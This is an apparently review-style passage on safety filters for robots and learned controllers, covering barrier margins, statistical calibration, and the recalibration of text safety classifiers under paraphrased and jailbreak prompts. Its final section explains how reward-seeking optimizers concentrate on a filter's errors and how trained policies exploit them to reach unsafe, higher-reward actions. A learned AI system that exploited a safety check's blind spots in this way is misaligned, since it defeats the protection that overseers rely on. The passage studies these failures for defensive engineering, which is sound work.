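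A slightly larger set is acceptable if the added states are also safe. The robot by the wall has a margin of 20 cm, so it can tolerate an error of 3 cm per step but would touch the wall at 4 cm per step. Wabersich and colleagues suggest building such a margin into the safety requirement, which can make a more complicated filter unnecessary.

The robot must also be able to recover. The 2021 definition requires every state, including those outside the safe set, to have some action that satisfies the barrier condition. At 5 cm past the line, the robot can hold its position only if its motors can produce 1 cm of retreat per step. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to disturbances added to a humanoid robot's motor commands, again assuming they are bounded.

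### Planning with a tube

The barrier filter checks only one step ahead. A predictive filter plans a backup path from the next state to a region where the system can safely remain, and lets the planner's action through if one exists. With a perfect model, it is easy to prove that a backup path will still exist after one step, because the rest of the old path is still available and the filter only has to add one more safe step at the end.

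A disturbance breaks this argument because it pushes the robot off its planned path. Tube-based filters plan a nominal path as if there were no disturbances, and keep a tube around that path clear of obstacles. A second controller steers the robot back towards the path whenever it strays. The tube must be wide enough to contain every deviation the disturbances can cause.

Suppose that the steering controller halves any deviation at each step, and that a disturbance can then add up to 0.1 m. A robot that starts on the path can be 0.1 m away after one step, 0.15 m after two and 0.175 m after three. The deviation never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 m, so a tube with a radius of 0.2 m is enough. If the disturbance can actually reach 0.2 m, the robot can be 0.3 m from the path after two steps, and the deviation can approach 0.4 m. The filter has checked for obstacles only within 0.2 m of the path,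 so it can no longer guarantee that the robot will avoid them.

The tube's controller carries over only 50% of an earlier error, so a steady error can at most double. By the same arithmetic, a steady error could grow fivefold in the barrier filter, where 80% of an earlier shortfall carried over.

The filter does not need the full radius at every point of the plan. In Wabersich and colleagues' version, the margin is zero at the present state and grows along the path. With the numbers above, it would be 0.1 m at the first step, 0.15 m at the second and 0.175 m at the third. After the robot takes one step, the old plan's second step becomes the new plan's first, so its required margin drops from 0.15 m to 0.1 m. The 0.05 m this frees exactly covers what remains of a 0.1 m disturbance after the controller has halved it. The old path therefore still qualifies, and the proof still holds.

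Wabersich and colleagues report a simulation in which software tuned a drone's landing controller by trial and error. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without a filter, but it kept to its safety limits in all 240 trials with a predictive filter that used growing margins. The designers had aimed for a 90% probability of satisfying the constraints. Under the supporting theorem, suitable margins exist if the error bound varies slowly enough from one state to another. The theorem's constants are hard to calculate, so the designers chose the size of the margins by experiment.

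Better calculations can also make a filter less restrictive under the same disturbance bound. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) presents a filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances. In a numerical example, the filter has a larger safe set than earlier predictive filters and changes the planner's actions less often and less severely.

### When the filter misreads the present state

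According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), most robust versions of the barrier condition still ignore errors in the estimated state. For the robot by the wall, these errors are fairly harmless. The filter lets the robot approach by a fifth of the measured h at each step, so if the sensor overestimates the distance by up to 3 cm, the robot can move at most 0.6 cm too far. Dividing 0.6 by γ gives a violation of at most 3 cm, the same as the sensor error. An unmodelled push of 3 cm at every step can cause a violation of 15 cm, because each push moves the robot, whereas a wrong reading only changes where it stops.

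Errors in other quantities can matter more. The braking filter in the first section brakes 25 m before an obstacle when the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. If the speedometer shows 18 m/s at that speed, the filter brakes only when the obstacle is about 20 m away, which is too late for the car to stop. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so a reading that is 10% too low makes the calculated distance 19% too short.

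Measurement-robust barrier functions handle measurement error by making the filter's condition strict enough to hold for the true state, given a known bound on how far the estimate can be from it. If a speedometer is accurate to within 2 m/s, the filter has to brake as early at a reading of 18 m/s as it would at a true speed of 20 m/s. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove a guarantee of this kind and demonstrate the filter on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. The guarantee doesn't assume perfect measurement, but it does assume a bound on the error, and a camera that occasionally misidentifies what it sees may not have a useful one.

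### The price of a large margin

A safe set that is valid for a range of errors is also valid for any smaller range inside it, as Wabersich and colleagues show for filters based on reachability analysis. An overly large margin therefore doesn't invalidate the proof, but it can make the filter more restrictive than necessary, as it did for the car that stopped 15 m short on a dry road.

With a 3 cm margin and γ = 0.2, the robot by the wall must satisfy h(next) ≥ 0.8 · h(current) + 3. At h = 15 cm, this forbids any further approach. Even a robot with a perfect model must therefore stay at least 35 cm from the wall, although the rule requires only 20 cm.

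Trakas and colleagues measured how much a margin slows a robot in a simulated maze of walls and cones. Random displacements that were missing from the model disturbed the robot, but the researchers knew the largest possible displacement, so they could set a margin that was certain to be sufficient. They ran each version 200 times. Without a filter, the robot broke the barrier condition in 55.7% of time steps and took 42.2 seconds on average. With a filter but no margin, violations fell to 24.9% of time steps and the average time rose to 48.7 seconds. With the full margin, there were no violations and the average time was 54.4 seconds. These figures do not show how many collisions the margin prevented, because a robot can break the barrier condition by approaching an obstacle too fast while it is still some distance away.

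A larger margin can stop the machine altogether. Wabersich and colleagues describe an experiment in which a four-legged robot stood still because its filter overestimated the uncertainty. The robot began to move around the obstacles after the designers adjusted the filter using a person's judgments of the robot's behaviour.

Sometimes the filter allows no action at all, not even standing still. Suppose the robot with the 3 cm margin is in the middle of a corridor 60 cm wide, so that h is 10 cm on both sides (ignoring the width of the robot). The filter requires a predicted h of at least 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11 cm on each side. The robot would have to be at least 31 cm from both walls, which is impossible in a 60 cm corridor. The filter's optimisation problem is then infeasible, even though the robot is well clear of both walls. With this margin, the filter allows no action in any corridor narrower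 than 70 cm.

For such cases, Wabersich and colleagues recommend slack variables, which let the filter exceed its limits at a heavy penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the filter exceeds the limits only when it has no alternative, and otherwise produces the same output as the strict version. They describe a test in which a person drove a miniature racing car normally for four seconds and then deliberately steered badly. A filter with slack variables kept the car on the track. But the slack is not guaranteed to return to zero, so the system may remain outside the set where the original proof applies.

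### Adapting the model during operation

A filter needs a smaller margin if it can correct its model while the system is running. Many adaptive filters do this by gradually adjusting an estimate of some unknown quantity, such as the force of the wind. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed bank of candidate models, each with a different combination of wind, drag and payload. At every step, the filter ranks the candidates by how well they would have predicted the last few movements, then enforces the barrier condition for the best candidate, or for all those within some tolerance of the best. A tolerance of zero gives a purely adaptive filter, and a very large one gives a robust filter that allows for every model in the bank.

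The test used a simulated drone that had to descend through five gates, each an 84 cm gap between two obstacles. The side wind reversed direction three times without warning, and a payload missing from the filters' models made the drone 30% heavier. The planner steered straight for the goal, so only the filter could avoid the obstacles. The drone started from the same 26 random positions with each filter.

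| Filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true wind, drag and payload | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank of candidate models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive estimate with a robust margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive estimate from prediction errors | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Adaptive estimate from a disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust against a fixed worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
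| Fixed model without wind, drag or payload | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter avoided every obstacle by climbing out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and staying out. The comparison may be unfair to robust filters in general, because this one applied its worst-case condition only to the drone's total thrust, not to the tilt that moves it sideways. The three other adaptive filters were also at a disadvantage, because they estimated an additional force on the drone, whereas the bank included the payload's effect on how strongly the drone responds to its motors.

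In every collision that AL-Sunni and colleagues observed with those three filters, the drone was near an obstacle and the filter found no action that satisfied all its conditions. The software then passed on the command from the planner, which did not account for obstacles. The immediate cause was therefore a fallback that did not protect the drone, although model error may have brought the drone into that position.

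The researchers also flew a real drone, a small Crazyflie, past an obstacle while a fan blew it sideways. The drone crossed the safety limit in six of eight flights with a fixed-model filter and in none with the adaptive filter. In a hovering test with the same fan, the drone with the fixed model crashed after about eight seconds. The adaptive filter also coped with a weight swinging on a rope and the sudden change when the researchers cut the rope. These are small tests, and a motion-capture system measured the drone's position, so they show how the filter handles model errors but not large errors in the estimated state.

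While the model adapts, the filter still depends on its margin. The Crazyflie's filter ranked models on the last three movements, about 0.06 seconds of flight, so data from before a change soon dropped out. A longer window would make the filter adapt more slowly, and a shorter one would make it more easily misled by noise. Even a three-step delay can matter near a limit. If the robot by the wall is already at the line when the unmodelled push on it suddenly rises from 0 to 3 cm, it can be more than 7 cm past the line by the time the model catches up.

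AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system safe if the bank always contains a model whose prediction of h is no more optimistic than reality, the tolerance is wide enough to retain that model, and the filter always finds a permissible action. If actions affect h only after a delay, the proof also needs an assumption about how abruptly conditions can change. The filter cannot check during flight whether it has retained a suitable model, because the model that best fits recent movements may not be the one that matters most for the obstacle ahead. The researchers chose the tolerance by trial and set it to zero in the hardware tests, so those flights are evidence of how the filter performs but do not confirm that the theorem's conditions held.

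A wider tolerance kept the simulated drone farther from obstacles. Over the original course and several variants, the drone's median closest distance rose from 16.7 cm with zero tolerance to 26.7 cm with the widest tolerance tested. Like a fixed margin, the tolerance gives up space to protect against errors, but its effect is largest when recent data leave several models plausible.

### Errors that have no useful bound

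A known bound, whether from physical limits or from data, suits errors that have a typical size and act on quantities already in the model, such as wind, friction and sensor noise. It does not suit a missing obstacle. Suppose someone leaves a box on the floor, and h contains only the distance to the wall. If the model predicts the robot's movements perfectly, the barrier loss is zero at every step until the robot hits the box. No amount of data on past losses would reveal the problem, because the losses measure errors in predicting h, not the omission of the box from h.

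If the robot detects the box only at the last moment, h may drop from 200 cm to 10 cm in one step. In principle, a designer could treat this as a 190 cm disturbance. With γ = 0.2, the necessary margin would keep the robot 9.5 m from the edge of the safe set whenever the model was right, so it could not operate in an ordinary room.

A barrier function can also leave out part of the machine's own state. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep h non-negative forever while other variables grow without limit, even when the model is exact and the system would be stable without the filter. A margin on h does not help, because h never comes close to crossing its limit. Choi and colleagues derive additional conditions under which the whole state stays bounded, and recommend checking them before using a barrier filter.

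A failed actuator violates the bound in another way, because the error depends on what the filter commands. Suppose the robot's motor fails while the draught is pushing it 1 cm per step towards the wall. At 5 cm past the line, the filter commands a retreat to 4 cm, but the robot drifts to 6 cm, an error of 2 cm. At 10 cm past the line, the filter commands a retreat to 8 cm, but the robot drifts to 11 cm, an error of 3 cm. The error grows with the commanded correction, so the robot keeps drifting until it reaches the wall.

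Wabersich and colleagues list component failures among the open problems for safety filters. They argue that a filter needs a way to detect and compensate for such failures, since its model may otherwise be unreliable. A bank of candidate models could include one for a dead motor, but a designer would have to anticipate that fault, and the remaining motors would have to be able to carry out whatever action the filter chose.

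## Can the safety margin be estimated from data?

The margins in barrier and tube filters are calculated from a known bound on the model's error. Engineers often have no such bound but may have records of the system's past runs. Several statistical methods turn those records into a threshold or a margin with a stated error rate. Instead of a known bound, each method relies on an assumption about how future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

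### Ranking held-out hazards

Suppose a filter gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses those that score at or above a threshold. To set the threshold by conformal calibration, the engineer collects n hazards (actions that led to a failure) that nobody used to train the filter. The engineer sorts their scores from lowest to highest, chooses the largest acceptable miss rate δ, and calculates

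k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the k-th smallest score. With 99 hazards and δ = 5%, k is 5, so the filter refuses any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest hazard.

A new hazard brings the number of scores to 100. The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The filter misses the new hazard only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the filter is badly trained, although poor scoring usually makes it refuse more safe actions. With fewer than 19 hazards, k is zero for δ = 5% and there is no threshold to use.

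Scores are exchangeable if the old and new hazards are independent draws from one distribution and the engineer fixed the scoring method before seeing the calibration hazards. Hazards from the same drive are not independent, so in their maze experiment Mootz and colleagues took only one from each of 598 recorded episodes. For δ = 2%, k was 11. Tightening the limit to δ = 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% for the filter with the separate safety encoder, and from 30% to 67% for the filter on the unchanged world model.

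The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but a robot's filter is based on only one of them. If no two scores are equal, about one in twenty sets of 99 hazards produces a filter that misses more than 9% of new hazards. With 999 hazards, that figure is just over 6%. An engineer with 99 hazards who wants 95% confidence that this particular filter misses at most 5% has to use the second-lowest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-lowest.

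### When the hazards change

Suppose the filter is calibrated to miss 5% of hazards, but a fifth of the hazards the robot later meets are of a new kind that always scores below the threshold. The filter still misses 5% of the familiar hazards but misses all of the new ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. This rate could not have been estimated from the calibration data, which contain no hazards of the new kind.

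The miss rate can also rise without any new kind of hazard if the mix of hazards changes. With the unchanged world model, the maze filter missed the block far more often than the walls, so it would miss a larger share of hazards in a building with fewer walls and more loose obstacles.

Distributionally robust calibration allows for such changes in advance. The engineer states how far the future distribution may be from the recorded one, and the threshold must work for every distribution within that distance. One measure is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the probability of a miss is 5% under the recorded distribution and the distance is at most 0.2, the probability under the new distribution is at most 5% + 20% = 25%. The example above comes close to this worst case, which occurs when the new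 hazards replace only hazards that the filter would have caught.

A filter that must guarantee 5% despite a distance of 0.2 has to refuse everything, because a new kind of hazard could make up 20% of cases and receive any score. For a distance of 0.03, calibrating at 2% would be enough. Someone still has to choose the distance, which cannot be estimated from records made before the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to control methods based on Wasserstein distances or f-divergences (a family of measures that includes total variation), because those methods require exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions.

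### A margin that changes its own data

Conformal calibration can also set the margin of a barrier filter. The engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest model error in each, and uses the fifth-largest of those errors as the margin. The largest error in a new run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the margin, provided the robot behaves as it did in the recordings. But adding the margin to the filter changes how the robot behaves. It might stay farther from the walls and so drive more often on a rug where its wheels slip.

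The margin determines the filter's actions, the actions determine which states the system visits, and the errors in those states determine what the margin should have been. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a circular dependence. In their example, a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. A position x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, a command u moves x at velocity u, but the real velocity is −(1 + x)u, so x moves in the opposite direction.

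During calibration the command is always −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but x actually rises, so every run is safe. The model errors are large, however, and covering them in 90% of the runs takes a margin of about 1.34. With this margin, the filter commands at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which the model predicts will push x firmly away from the limit. This command actually pushes x across the limit in every run, whereas a filter with no margin would have kept the system safe. The model error also exceeds the margin in every run, because a stronger command produces a larger error.

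Reversed motors are rare, but the same circularity exists wherever the error depends on the state or the command. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with it by changing the margin in rounds. In each round they run the current filter, record new errors and compute the conformal bound q. Using the new margin will change the errors again, so they add an allowance that grows with the size of the change:

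new margin ≥ q + κ · |new margin − old margin|

Here κ is the most that the largest error in a run can rise per unit change in the margin. Suppose the old margin is 3 cm, q is 2 cm and κ is 0.25. The smallest new margin that satisfies the condition is then 2.2 cm, because 2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 2.2. If q is still 2 cm after the next round, the margin can fall to 2.04 cm. If q is 4 cm when the old margin is 3 cm, the margin has to rise to about 4.3 cm, which is more than the recorded errors alone would require.

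The resulting guarantee applies to each round and has two probabilities. An engineer might have 95% confidence that the recorded runs are representative enough for at least 90% of the next round's runs to stay safe. This avoids averaging over calibration sets but requires more data. The proof also assumes that all rounds draw their starting states from the same distribution and that the barrier condition can still be satisfied with the new margin. The first margin does not have to be safe, so the early runs may include violations.

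The engineer now has to know κ rather than guess the distance between two distributions. Deriving κ theoretically requires limits on how abruptly the real system responds to changes in state and command, and the resulting value grows exponentially with the length of the run. The margin has been proven to settle near a stable value only if κ is below one third. An engineer can at least study κ on the machine itself, which is not possible for future hazards. But κ covers only the shift that the filter causes, so the guarantee no longer applies if, for example, someone wets the floor between rounds.

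### A separate margin for every state

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. Engineers can fit one to the measured errors of their environment model. The margin in each state is then the estimated error plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them.

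Suppose a robot has often driven at 1 m/s, and the process estimates a model error of 1 cm per step with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. If the margin is the estimate plus three standard deviations, it is 1.6 cm. At 2 m/s, which the robot has never tried, the estimate might still be 1 cm but with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the margin would be 4 cm. The filter therefore uses a wider margin for unfamiliar states before the robot enters them. Conformal calibration cannot do this, because it ranks only the errors that occurred.

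The standard deviation depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies from one state to the next. If an oil patch lies between two places where the robot measured little slip, the Gaussian process will predict a small error on the patch, with a small standard deviation. Trakas and colleagues note that safety guarantees from Gaussian processes rely on a well-calibrated model, but calibration is what the engineer would like to establish from the data.

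### Correcting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how new cases resemble old ones. It continually corrects the filter so that the long-run share of misses approaches a target α. After step t, the filter updates a working miss rate a by the rule

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the last prediction was wrong by more than the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size that the engineer chooses. The filter sets its next margin from past errors as if a were the permitted miss rate. A miss lowers a and widens the margin, while a success does the reverse. With α = 5% and λ = 0.05, one miss lowers a by 4.75 percentage points and one success raises it by 0.25, so it takes 19 successes to cancel a miss.

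Gibbs and Candès proved in 2021 that, for any sequence of data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + λ)/(λT). If α and a₁ are both 5% and λ is 0.05, the average miss rate after 1,000 steps is between 3% and 7%.

An average does not limit when the misses occur. A rate of 5% over 1,000 steps permits 50 misses in a row. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is five seconds of wrong predictions, which is long enough for a crash. How long a run of misses can last depends on λ, because the rule eventually lowers a so far that the filter refuses the planner's action. Starting with a at 5%, this takes one or two misses if λ = 0.05, but more than 50 if λ = 0.001. A long period without misses also weakens the protection. After 380 successes in a row, the filter with λ = 0.05 has raised a from 5% to 100%, and it may then take about 20 consecutive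 misses to force a refusal.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to filters that work from camera images. The filter predicts how safe the next state will be, compares the prediction with its assessment one step later, and widens its margin if the prediction overestimated safety. In one simulation, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The researchers had trained the filter at constant speed, then varied the speed and steering at random. In runs of about 600 steps, the car spent an average of 17.8 steps below the safety limit without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. The car reached all its goals in every case.

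The difference was larger in a harder simulation with movable obstacles. Out of 1,000 steps, the car spent 287 below the limit without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 36 with an adaptive filter whose target miss rate was 20%. Lowering the target to 10% reduced this to 20 steps. But the fixed and adaptive filters all used the fallback more than 40% of the time, and the car reached about one goal per run instead of six.

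For these counts, Huriot and colleagues judged safety by the same learned value that the filter uses, not by collisions, so an obstacle that this value overlooks would affect neither the adaptation nor the results. They describe the guarantee as soft and claim only that the fallback is the safest policy the system has learned, not that it is safe.

### Testing a smaller margin

Trakas and colleagues start from a margin known to be large enough and look for evidence that a smaller one would do. Their method uses e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a candidate margin is too small, meaning that at every step the model error has at least a 10% chance of exceeding it.

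The evidence E starts at 1. After each step, the filter multiplies E by 1.05 if the error stayed within the candidate margin and by 0.55 if it did not. If the true probability of exceeding the margin is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so E does not grow on average. If the probability is higher, E shrinks on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies that E has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When E reaches 20, the filter can therefore reject the hypothesis that the probability is at least 10% and certify the margin, with an error probability of at most 5%.

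If every observation is clean, this takes 62 steps, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6 and 1.05⁶¹ is about 19.6. A single exceedance means the filter needs another 12 clean observations. The factors amount to a bet on the margin. A bolder bet that multiplied the evidence by 1.11 after each clean observation would certify the margin after 29 clean observations, but one exceedance would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. The full method avoids choosing a single bet size by running several in parallel and averaging their evidence.

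The filter can check the evidence after every step without increasing the error probability, whereas an ordinary significance test requires a sample size fixed in advance. The observations don't have to be independent, and the filter may change the robot's behaviour during the test. This is an advance for robots that learn while operating, because earlier conformal methods either need an offline calibration set or control only the average error.

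However, the certificate establishes only that the risk was below 10% at some unidentified moment during the test. On day 725 of a simulated series of share prices, the test certified a margin of 2.3% for daily losses, but the risk of exceeding it later rose above the limit again. To use a certified margin now, the filter needs a bound on how much the risk can have risen since the test, given the changes in the robot's state, its commands and the disturbances. If the possible rise is too large, the filter returns to the starting margin. That margin must be sufficient everywhere and always leave the filter a permissible action, but a large margin leaves none in a narrow corridor. The method can therefore make an existing safe margin less restrictive, but it cannot supply one.

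Trakas and colleagues tested the method in their simulated maze with a risk limit of 30% per step, again with 200 runs per filter. They compared it with adaptive conformal inference and with quantile tracking, a related method that directly adjusts the margin after each miss or success.

| Filter | Average margin, as a share of the full margin | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs that exceeded the risk limit at least once |
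|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, with a simple bound on rising risk | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, with a detailed bound on rising risk | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |

The last column shows how often a filter that controls an average can be above its limit at a particular moment. The two adaptive methods are designed only to achieve an average of 30%, so these failures do not mean that they missed their target. The certified filter with the detailed bound finished in 51.3 seconds, about the same as quantile tracking and 3.1 seconds faster than the full margin. With the simple bound, certification saved no time. The detailed bound saved time by using the shapes of nearby obstacles and the known pattern of disturbances, which a robot in an ordinary building may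 not have.

A limit of 30% per step is also high. Trakas and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance of ever leaving the safe set, and with the settings in the table, this bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. The robot did much better because exceeding the margin rarely means leaving the safe set, but the theorem alone does not show that a whole trip is likely to be safe.

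### Recalibrating a text classifier

A robot can keep correcting its margin because it usually observes the result of its action at the next step, but a content classifier rarely gets feedback that quickly. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a form of recalibration that needs no new labels on four classifiers. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are large language models trained to screen text, while DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are much smaller.

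Leong's conformal layer compares the classifier's score with those of labelled examples and lists the labels, "harmless" or "harmful", that remain plausible. If the list contains exactly one label, the system uses it. Otherwise the layer abstains. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is on the list. On ordinary harmless prompts, coverage was between 88% and 91.5%, against a target of 90%. When Leong switched to paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage fell to 39.5% for DeBERTa and 17.5% for Llama Guard.

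The standard correction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. To find them, a simple statistical model learns to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using the classifier's internal description of each. This raised DeBERTa's coverage on the paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%, but for the other three classifiers it added at most 10 percentage points on any of the three kinds of shift tested. Their internal descriptions contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts the model could separate old from new perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, which left the calibration practically unchanged and produced no error message.

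Leong then compressed each description to 32 numbers, which made perfect separation impossible. On a set of real jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers the correction failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both. Leong measured this improvement only on the jailbreak prompts.

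The test also changed the mix of labels along with the wording, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful. Reweighting assumes that only the inputs change and that the relation between input and label stays the same. Leong describes the method as a heuristic with no guarantee and did not measure how often the layer abstained. The coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret, because a layer that lists both labels for every prompt has 100% coverage but never reaches a decision.

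## Why do optimizers find the filter's errors?

The calibration methods in the previous section estimate how often a filter errs on actions like those in its records. But when a planner searches for reward, its choices can concentrate on the filter's mistakes even if the environment has not changed. A filter that changes the planner's command as little as possible lets the planner go up to the boundary of the safe set. If reward rises towards the boundary, as it does for a delivery robot that saves time by cutting corners, the planner will favour actions near the boundary, which the filter is most likely to misjudge.

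### The best of a hundred actions

Suppose every action has a true safety between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an action is unsafe if its value is negative. The filter measures this value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1, and accepts the action if the result is at least zero. It accepts an action at −0.1 about 16% of the time and one at −0.2 about 2% of the time. Averaged over the whole range, the chance that a random action is unsafe and still passes is

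½ · 0.1 · 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.01995

The filter accepts half of all actions, so a random accepted action is unsafe about 4% of the time.

Now suppose the planner considers 100 actions and takes the most rewarding one that passes, and that reward rises as true safety falls. Any unsafe action that passes has a higher reward than every safe one, so the planner chooses an unsafe action if the filter wrongly passes even one of the 100. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.01995)¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the filter is as accurate as before and only the planner's way of choosing has changed.

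A safety margin helps a lot when the planner has few candidates to choose from. If the filter accepts only actions that measure at least 0.3, the chance that a random action is unsafe and passes falls to about 1.9 in 100,000, and the best of 100 candidates is unsafe about 0.2% of the time. However, the filter then refuses about 30% of safe actions, compared with 4% without the margin. With a million candidates, an average of 19 unsafe actions would pass, and the planner would again be almost certain to take one.

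Learned policies can make that many attempts. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained each policy for about a million steps to dock a simulated spacecraft. Those steps cover many different situations, so the policy makes fewer than a million attempts at any one decision. But if a filter always makes the same error in the same situation, a policy that has found the error can collect the reward each time it returns there.

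The calculation assumes that the filter's errors on different candidates are independent. If a camera misjudges the distance to an obstacle, one error may apply to all 100 candidates and shift the filter's whole boundary. The planner's choice is then unsafe about 42% of the time, and no number of candidates can raise this above 50%. With a margin of 0.3, the rate stays below 0.14% even for a million candidates, because an unsafe action can pass only if the shared error exceeds three standard deviations. When that happens, the planner can keep getting unsafe actions through until the error changes. Most filters probably fall between fully independent and fully shared errors, since similar actions tend to receive similar errors.

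### The optimizer's curse

A related effect in decision analysis is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Suppose ten investments are all worth 100, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 10. The highest estimate will be about 115 on average. Each estimate is correct on average, but an investor who picks the highest estimate also picks the highest error. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does well on its training data partly by fitting the noise. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares definitions of the bias, and the relevant one for a filter is the gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value.

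An investor maximizes the estimate, whereas the planner maximizes reward and only needs the filter's estimate to pass a threshold. The bias then arises because only actions whose estimates pass are accepted. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this bias for a proposed change that is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. The error averages zero over all measurements, but 1.53 standard deviations over those that lead to acceptance. In the filter example, an action with a true safety of −0.1 therefore has an average measured safety of about +0.05 when it passes. An engineer who reviewed only the scores of accepted actions would not notice the error.

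### Errors where the reward is

The example also assumes that errors are as likely for rewarding actions as for others. But a learned filter may be least accurate on the actions that the planner ranks highest. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) traces this to the usual training of a safety critic, a neural network that scores how close an action will bring the robot to failure. The critic learns from a policy that optimizes only for safety. If the task involves a bag, that policy may never grasp it, so the critic rarely gets data on what happens when the robot drags the bag along a table, even though it must score such actions in use.

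Policies can exploit learned simulators for the same reason. During training, the policy receives the reward the simulator predicts, so it drifts towards actions whose reward the simulator overestimates. The more thoroughly the policy optimizes this reward, the less reliably the simulator's average accuracy indicates its accuracy on the actions the policy chooses.

A hand-written model can have the same weakness. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies through several filters in a simulation of an object that moves along a line, like a cart on a rail. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away. The cart's acceleration could not exceed 1, but one filter treated the cart as if it could change speed instantly.

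| Controller or filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Barrier filter with the correct model | −219.4 | 100% |
| Barrier filter without the acceleration limit, γ-like setting of 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Barrier filter without the acceleration limit, setting of 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| Learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter with a quarter of the safety penalty in its training | −208.2 | 0.01% |

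A setting of 3 allows a speed of up to three times the remaining distance. The cart may therefore travel at 1.5 when it is half a unit from the limit, but it then needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 units to stop. With a setting of 0.5, it may travel at only 0.25 at that distance and can stop within about 0.03 units. This is why the incorrect model was disastrous in the permissive filter but almost harmless in the cautious one.

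The two policies that earned higher returns than the best possible safe controller had practically no safe runs. Anyone who compared only the returns would have preferred them. A return above the best safe return is a warning sign, but it is hard to use in a real task because the best safe return is usually unknown. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of optimization from model error, because Zhang and colleagues did not send random actions through the same filters.

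Other results from the same work suggest that optimizers don't always find errors. When the researchers froze the accurate learned filter and trained a new policy against it, 99.98% of runs were safe. But the cart has only a position and a speed, which leaves few places for a filter to be wrong. In a harder car simulation, a new policy trained against the frozen filter was safe in every run.

The researchers also replaced the filter's usual correction with a search. If the critic rejected the policy's action, the search sampled 1,025 alternatives and, from those the critic accepted, took the one closest to the rejected action. In the car simulation, this reduced safe runs from 100% to 96.9% with the same policy and critic. The selection effect would produce such a drop, since the search favours actions just inside the critic's boundary, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the cause. With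 the cart, the search made no difference to safety.

### Training with the filter switched on

A policy developed without a filter can work badly with one. The policy may keep pushing against a limit while the filter pushes back, which makes the machine jerk. The machine may also come to rest in the wrong place, for instance against an obstacle directly between it and the goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that tuning the policy and the filter together can remove such resting points.

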